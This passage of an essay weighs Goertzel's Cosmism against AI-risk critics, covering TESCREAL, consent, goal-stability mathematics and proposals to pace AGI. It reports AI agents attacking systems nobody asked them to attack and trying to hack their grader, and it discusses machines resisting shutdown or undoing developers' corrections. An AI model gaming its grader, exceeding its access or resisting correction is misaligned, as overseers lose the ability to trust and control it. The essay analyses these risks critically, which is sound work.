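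Goertzel therefore wants to fix at least one value himself, compassion for all sentient beings. That too is a value that some people held in 2026 and others didn't, although it is much broader than a list of current opinions and more likely to last. So his disagreement with people who want to align AI is mostly about which values to build in and how specific to make them.

Engineers could also try to avoid preserving the prejudices of one year by giving a machine the lasting goal of caring about what people value, so that its behaviour changed as people changed their minds. Nobody knows how to do this reliably, but the same is true of building in compassion. Goertzel's objection to locking in the values of 2026 doesn't apply to such a machine. To reject this approach, he would need a reason why advanced AI should be free to outgrow human values altogether, even while those values are still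 improving.

Marta Lenartowicz and colleagues, who share his hopes for beneficial AGI, do give a reason. In a passage quoted on P2P Foundation's *Beneficial General Intelligence*, they write that people should never regard new intelligent entities merely as tools, and that these entities should be free to pursue their own individuation and self-transcendence. This moral claim about what people would owe to the machines depends on the machines having interests, because nobody wrongs a thermostat by fixing its setting. Even if the machines do have interests, their freedom would have limits, as ours does, just as parents who let their children form their own values still stop them from hurting other people.

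Goertzel predicts that nobody could keep an AI's values fixed, and this could be true whether or not machines have any right to freedom. He compares the attempt to *Jurassic Park*, where nature finds a way around every barrier. He expects that someone will connect a restricted system to something else, and that the combined system will then grow and evolve. His own team built OmegaCLAW, an experimental agent that can rewrite its own code, and he says that comparable systems shut in a box with limited data are "just not as interesting" as one connected to the internet. Other developers will be tempted to connect their systems for the same reason.

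This gives us good reason to expect that some developer will loosen the restrictions, but not that a machine that cares about human values must stop caring about them as it grows. If Goertzel is right that minds outgrow whatever engineers fix in them, we should expect them to outgrow the compassion he wants to build in too.

### Cosmism in the TESCREAL bundle

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, the best-known critics of modern Cosmism, attack it as part of a group of movements they call TESCREAL. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians wanted technology to bring endless growth. Rationalists are an online community devoted to better reasoning, effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, and longtermists give great weight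 to people who may live in the far future.

In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, Gebru and Torres argue that much of the drive to build AGI is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They say racism, ableism and other attitudes of that movement remain widespread among the people building AGI. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the people building them use talk of safety and of benefiting humanity to evade accountability. They urge researchers to work on well-defined tasks for which safety protocols can be developed.

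Globaia's simplified retelling of the paper presents Cosmism as the most expansive of the seven ideologies, in which people merge with technology and roam the stars. The phrases it quotes match the Manifesto's "Ten Cosmist Convictions", most of which Goertzel took from a list by his fellow futurist Giulio Prisco. Prisco explained that "will" in the list expresses an intention and doesn't mean these things are inevitable. In the list, some people will go on being human, and uploading a mind into a computer is optional.

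The critics have good reason to call this a promise of utopia. The ten convictions include bringing back the dead and achieving by science most of what religions have promised. One reader who agreed with Goertzel's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares commented that giving birth to AI "mind children" is "our cosmic destiny and duty". De Garis, who wants to build gods and worship them, fits this description at least as well.

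The charge of eugenics fits the Manifesto only in part. Eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock, and many of them supported sterilising people against their will. Goertzel also hopes for something better than present-day humans, but he rejects force, and he doesn't rank people by race, class or disability in his chapter on extinction. Still, people may feel pressure to accept even a voluntary change, since someone who stays unenhanced while everyone else changes may find it hard to get work. The phrase "legacy human" also lends the charge some support, because engineers use "legacy" for old systems they expect to replace.

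De Garis's extreme Cosmists come much closer than Goertzel to ranking minds by capacity and giving up humanity for the sake of greater ones. Goertzel comes near this only when he remarks that the values would win.

The most common reply is that the bundle doesn't exist. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan objects that Gebru and Torres treat quite different philosophies as one movement. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, an interview with Torres, the writer R.U. Sirius asks how many people really believe the whole package. Sirius has long associated with transhumanists and has trouble believing that anyone takes it so seriously.

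The critics are right that the groups overlap. Goertzel argued with the Extropians on their mailing list in the 1990s and later ran research at Yudkowsky's institute. But this overlap doesn't show that the groups share a programme. Goertzel and Yudkowsky now hold opposite views on whether anyone should build AGI, and Goertzel told Shapira that the right-wing libertarians on the Extropian list annoyed him because he was "sort of an anarcho-socialist".

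Goertzel agrees with Gebru and Torres that concentrated power is dangerous. He warns against leaving AGI to a small elite, and he is building a network that could run it on computers worldwide without any central owner or controller. De Garis's secret asteroid colony is a far better example of an elite that decides for everyone else. The critics have a stronger case against Goertzel on accountability. If a network with no owner or controller did serious harm, it would be hard to say who should answer for it or who could stop it.

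## Where the sides part: consent, lasting compassion and stopping

### Who may take the risk

De Garis's Terrans call the Cosmists selfish for risking the lives of people who never agreed to it. Critics now make a similar complaint about the AI companies. Torres (2026) accuses them in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent, despite their talk of respecting democracy.

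Goertzel's promise of choice doesn't answer this charge. He would let a legacy human leave her own mind unaltered, but somebody else's machine might still kill her, so the Terrans want a say in what other people build.

We let people impose some risks on others without asking. Airlines fly over houses without the owners' consent, but the danger is tiny and well measured, the owners can vote for governments that regulate airlines, and victims can claim compensation. Nobody can measure the danger from superintelligence, most of the people at risk have no vote in the countries where the leading companies work, and extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

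Cosmists can reply that a ban also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. In 2010 Goertzel wrote that anyone who avoids creating beneficial AGI because of speculative fears is "killing my grandma", since AGI could cure diseases and extend life. About 60 million people die every year, and many of them would have accepted a large risk for a cure. If AGI would save them, that is a serious objection to a ban. But a dying woman can accept a risk only for herself, as she does when she tries an untested drug, and AGI could also endanger her neighbour's children.

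Since neither side can get everyone's consent, people would need some procedure for deciding. Goertzel told Shapira about a proposal in *The Prometheus Project*, a 1968 book by the physicist Gerald Feinberg that Goertzel read as a child. Feinberg wanted the United Nations to put computers around the world so that people could vote on the purpose of the coming technologies. Goertzel now thinks that a benevolent world government setting the pace of AGI is a pleasant idea for science fiction. He may be right about the politics, but the difficulty of asking people isn't evidence that they would agree.

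A fair vote would show whether most people accept the risk, but not whether a majority has the right to risk the lives of the minority, or how small the danger must be before anyone may try to build such a mind. Those are moral questions, and better estimates of the danger would make them easier to answer only if the danger turned out to be very small or very large.

If the builders go ahead, people who refuse to change will need protection. The Amish can live without cars because the much stronger society around them respects their right to do so, and its courts enforce that right. No human court could hold a superintelligence to a promise. Legacy humans would depend on its goodwill, so Goertzel's offer of choice would help them only if the new minds keep caring about people.

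### Mind children

Goertzel's 2010 blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, attacked the institute where he had been research director. He complained that people there went from saying AGI might kill everyone to saying it almost certainly would. One of their arguments was that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans. In his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Goertzel repeats his earlier answer that developers will start their AGIs with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some people, so the results will be our "mind children".

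That is a good answer to the argument about random minds, but Yudkowsky and Soares make a different one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers of modern AI adjust billions of numbers until a system behaves well in training, and many different sets of drives could produce that behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes and gave them a taste for sugar and fat. Their descendants invented ice cream and contraception. An AI's drives could likewise differ from what its makers intended once it had new options, even though nobody had picked the AI at random.

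Goertzel hopes that greater intelligence would correct such a mistake. In *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI whose only goal is to make tiny titanium cubes. As it got smarter, it would get better at making cubes, but it wouldn't change its goal to friendship or justice, because that wouldn't produce more cubes.

Goertzel doubts that any superintelligence would be so narrow-minded, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect that either. They think a real AI would have a "giant mix of weird and sometimes-competing drives", and use the cubes to simplify the point. Such a mixture makes their conclusion less certain, because people with conflicting desires sometimes reflect on them and change their goals. Still, reflection can strengthen a machine's concern for people only if the machine already has some.

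A superintelligence might get some of its values from us. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that language models derive most of their values from the people whose texts they learned from. It also argues that a balance of many values helps an intelligence cope with an unpredictable world, so a superintelligence would not reduce them to one. This supports Goertzel, but people also wrote texts that praise conquest, and a mind could balance many values without giving human survival much weight.

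Goertzel's comparison of warm mammals with cold reptiles doesn't show that more intelligence would make a mind kinder. Crocodile mothers guard their nests and carry their young to the water, without a mammal's intelligence. Chimpanzees and bonobos are about equally intelligent, but chimpanzees are far more likely to kill their neighbours. An animal's way of life seems to explain at least as much of its kindness as its intelligence does.

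Experience with recent AI agents isn't reassuring either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program that graded their work. By Amodei's account, the agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, but this close cooperation did not make them gentler with outsiders.

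Shapira also expects machines to get steadily better at achieving whatever goals they have, which he sees as a problem because everyone acts in the same world and one agent's success can mean another's failure. Goertzel called this a "childish" way to look at the universe. He said he could beat his five-year-old daughter and her friends at all their playground games, but that this hardly sums up what he has achieved in life. But the children are safe with him because he cares about them, and Shapira doubts that a superintelligence would care about us.

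Goertzel doesn't think it is especially hard to raise a caring AGI. He pointed out that his three adult children turned out to be nice people. Shapira replied that much of their compassion may have been built in. Goertzel agreed that the capacity for compassion was built in, and said that engineers would have to design it into a machine before good parenting could bring it out.

### What the mathematics shows

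Goertzel told Shapira that, according to his mathematics, an AGI that is already compassionate and has the right design will probably stay compassionate as it rewrites itself, once its intelligence and resources pass some threshold. He cautioned that he has not shown this for an AGI that has barely reached human level, and that the result does not cover one that starts out nasty.

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, sets out the approach, with proofs that he only sketches. He gives the machine a metagoal, meaning a goal about its other goals. Write G(t) for the machine's goals at time t, and d for a measure of how much two sets of goals differ. The metagoal tells the machine to make each change in its goals smaller than the one before by a fixed factor c, which is less than 1:

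d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t−N)),

where N is the time between one check and the next. Suppose that c is one half and the first change has size 8. The later changes must be smaller than 4, 2, 1 and so on, so the goals can never move more than 16 from where they started. In general, the limit is the first change divided by (1 − c). If c is 0.9, the goals could move ten times as far as the first change took them.

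In practice, new experiences and accidents keep disturbing the goals, so Goertzel expects the changes to settle at a small size instead of disappearing. But small changes can add up. If each one moves the goals one unit in a random direction, then after 10,000 changes the goals will typically be about 100 units from where they started.

Goertzel also argues that the metagoal would make any two versions of the machine more alike, so that every starting point would lead to the same stable pattern. This doesn't follow, because a kind machine and a cruel one could each keep its goals unchanged and never become more alike. And if every starting point did lead to the same pattern, starting with a kind machine would make no difference in the long run, which is the opposite of what Goertzel hopes to show. These objections don't affect the simpler claim that a machine whose changes keep shrinking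 can't drift far. But that claim applies to any goals, so the metagoal would preserve cruelty just as well as compassion.

Goertzel lists seven ways his argument could fail, including rare catastrophic shocks and self-modifications that gradually work around the metagoal. He also suggests that a machine could set aside its limits on changing its goals if it couldn't survive or grow under them. This exception is worrying because the threat to the machine's survival might be people who had lost trust in it and were trying to switch it off.

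His case for superintelligence rests partly on simulation. A mind with enough computing power could try out a change on a simulated version of itself and see whether its goals survived. A mind near human level couldn't model itself and the world well enough to do this reliably. Goertzel's OmegaCLAW agents do try changes on a clone first, but mainly to avoid disabling themselves, as some had done. Shapira worries that an early AGI might settle on goals that are terrible for us before it reaches the stage where goals become stable, and that stability would then make things worse.

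In his 2026 essay *Goals That Grow Back*, Goertzel describes a way to make values more durable. He asks what would happen if someone deleted the sentence that states a mind's goal. Most current AI systems would lose the goal, but an honest person's habits, memories and relationships would rebuild it. He wants machines whose values grow back in the same way. He also measures a machine's drift against the intended goal itself, which deals with the problem of small changes adding up.

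Suppose repair halves the slippage after each change, and each new change adds at most 2. Starting from zero, the slippage can reach 2, then 3, then 3.5, but never 4. If repair can't keep up, the value can disappear even though each step looks harmless. Engineers could test this by damaging a copy of the machine and timing its recovery, but Goertzel had not yet run these experiments when he wrote the essay.

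Goertzel himself asks whether persistence is the same as goodness "or just stubbornness". One reader commented that a machine with a deeply held value might treat a correction as damage and restore the old goal. This would help if a thief tried to remove the machine's compassion, but it would be disastrous if its developers were trying to fix their own mistake.

Experiments could settle part of this dispute. Developers could train models of increasing ability in the same way, instilling bad values in some, and check whether the more capable models behaved better when nothing indicated that they were being observed. If badly trained models reliably became kinder as their ability increased, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to explain why. If the models only became better at achieving their goals, Goertzel would have to rely entirely on starting with the right values. Even good results would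 leave some doubt about a superintelligence, which could differ from every system tested.

### Can anyone stop the work?

De Garis thought money and military rivalry would keep the work going, because customers would pay for cleverer machines and no army would let a rival get ahead. Both pressures were easy to see in September 2026. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic, which makes Claude, was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a possible market of $30 trillion. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Trump's Uninformed Blundering About the AI Slowdown Could Literally Threaten Humankind's Future* that President Trump disliked the idea of a slowdown and wanted to beat China.

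In his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Goertzel calls halting development "next to impossible by this point". Karpf argues that no AI future is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, treats inevitability as a story told by technology leaders who also present themselves as the only people able to keep everyone safe. Governments can hold back a technology, as they largely have with human cloning. But AI would be much harder to stop, because few people expected cloning to bring military advantage or trillions of dollars.

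Amodei proposed the slowdown that Trump disliked. He says that AI progress has sped up sharply since about the summer because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. He also fears that a swarm more capable than OpenAI's could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

Amodei wants each leading company to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic has committed to this. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of AI development, and governments to seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. He says that pacing doesn't mean halting. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that even an extra year or two of safety work could now greatly reduce those dangers.

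Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, accepts that developers are proceeding without adequate care. But he thinks sincere worry has become mixed with self-interest and elitism, and he doesn't exempt himself from such mixed motives. He argues that people evolved both to look after themselves and to serve their group, and that they tell themselves flattering stories about how well they balance the two.

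This may be true of Amodei, who runs a company that is ahead in the race, but it doesn't show that outside evaluators are a bad idea. Goertzel also has an interest in the outcome, since he is building a rival system. His essay also contains an argument for slowing down. He thinks that minds, companies and countries usually go wrong when they struggle with others over limited resources, and an agreement that made the race less fierce would ease that struggle.

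Goertzel's better argument against delay is that people may destroy themselves without AGI. Shapira asked whether he put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 10% or more, and Goertzel said he didn't know how to calculate it, but the strength of his argument depends on that figure. If the chance is 10%, spread evenly over the years, ten years of waiting carry a risk of about 1.4%. Even if AGI would remove every other danger, a ten-year delay would improve humanity's chances of survival as long as it cut the risk from AGI by more than 1.4 percentage points. If the chance is 80%, ten years carry a risk of about 20%, and his case for hurrying is much stronger. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would carry a risk of under 0.3% on the lower figure and up to about 4% on the higher one.

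Goertzel wants AGI developed quickly and without central control. He argues that it is less likely to have narrow, destructive goals if thousands or millions of people help to build and govern it, and he compares this to open-source software, which anyone can inspect and improve. He also fears that alarm about AGI will push the work into secrecy or hand it to a small elite. These are good reasons to distrust a monopoly, but programmers can usually fix a fault in open-source software after its release, and there may be no second chance with a superintelligence.

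The number of developers also matters. Suppose that each has a one in a thousand chance of releasing a system that causes a catastrophe, and that nobody else can stop it. With ten independent developers, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1%. With a thousand, it is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Decentralisation is safe only if the other systems can usually contain a dangerous one. Shapira asked how this balance of power would work. Goertzel answered that a network of superintelligences could share their thoughts directly and would cooperate, because agents that share ideas can solve more hard problems than agents that hide them. But he expects the greatest danger earlier, while people still control AGIs of roughly human level and use them against each other. He gives less reason to expect cooperation during that period.

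Speeding everyone up would also help the companies Goertzel distrusts. In late 2026 the strongest public systems come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and are built around large language models, which he thinks lack the design needed for human-level AGI. He could still be right, but his own work already relies on such models. OmegaCLAW contains one, and he developed the paper behind *Goals That Grow Back* in long exchanges with Claude. When he spoke to Shapira, his team had not yet finished adding the compassionate goal system that is supposed to make its AGI safer.

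People who want to stop or slow the work disagree about what should happen afterwards. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy comes closest to the Terrans. In an interview on The Great Simplification (2026), he said people must never create general superintelligence, because controlling it would take a "perpetual safety machine" that never made a mistake. He wants a permanent ban and thinks a pause isn't enough.

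Yudkowsky and Soares would stop today's AI companies, but they share much of Goertzel's hope for the distant future and are not Terrans. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares tied his warning to modern methods and today's poor understanding of AI. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, he and Yudkowsky write that they too could love the strange minds humanity might one day build. Their colleague Malo Bourgon also told Clearer Thinking that a superintelligence people could properly steer would be great.

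How well an international agreement to slow or stop the work holds would depend mostly on whether outsiders can detect cheating. Anthropic's evaluators will test this on a small scale by checking whether one willing company keeps its promises. If they can tell, governments will have a method to try on less willing companies, and perhaps eventually on each other. A Terran ban would need such checks to work permanently, while Amodei needs them only for long enough to make AI safer.
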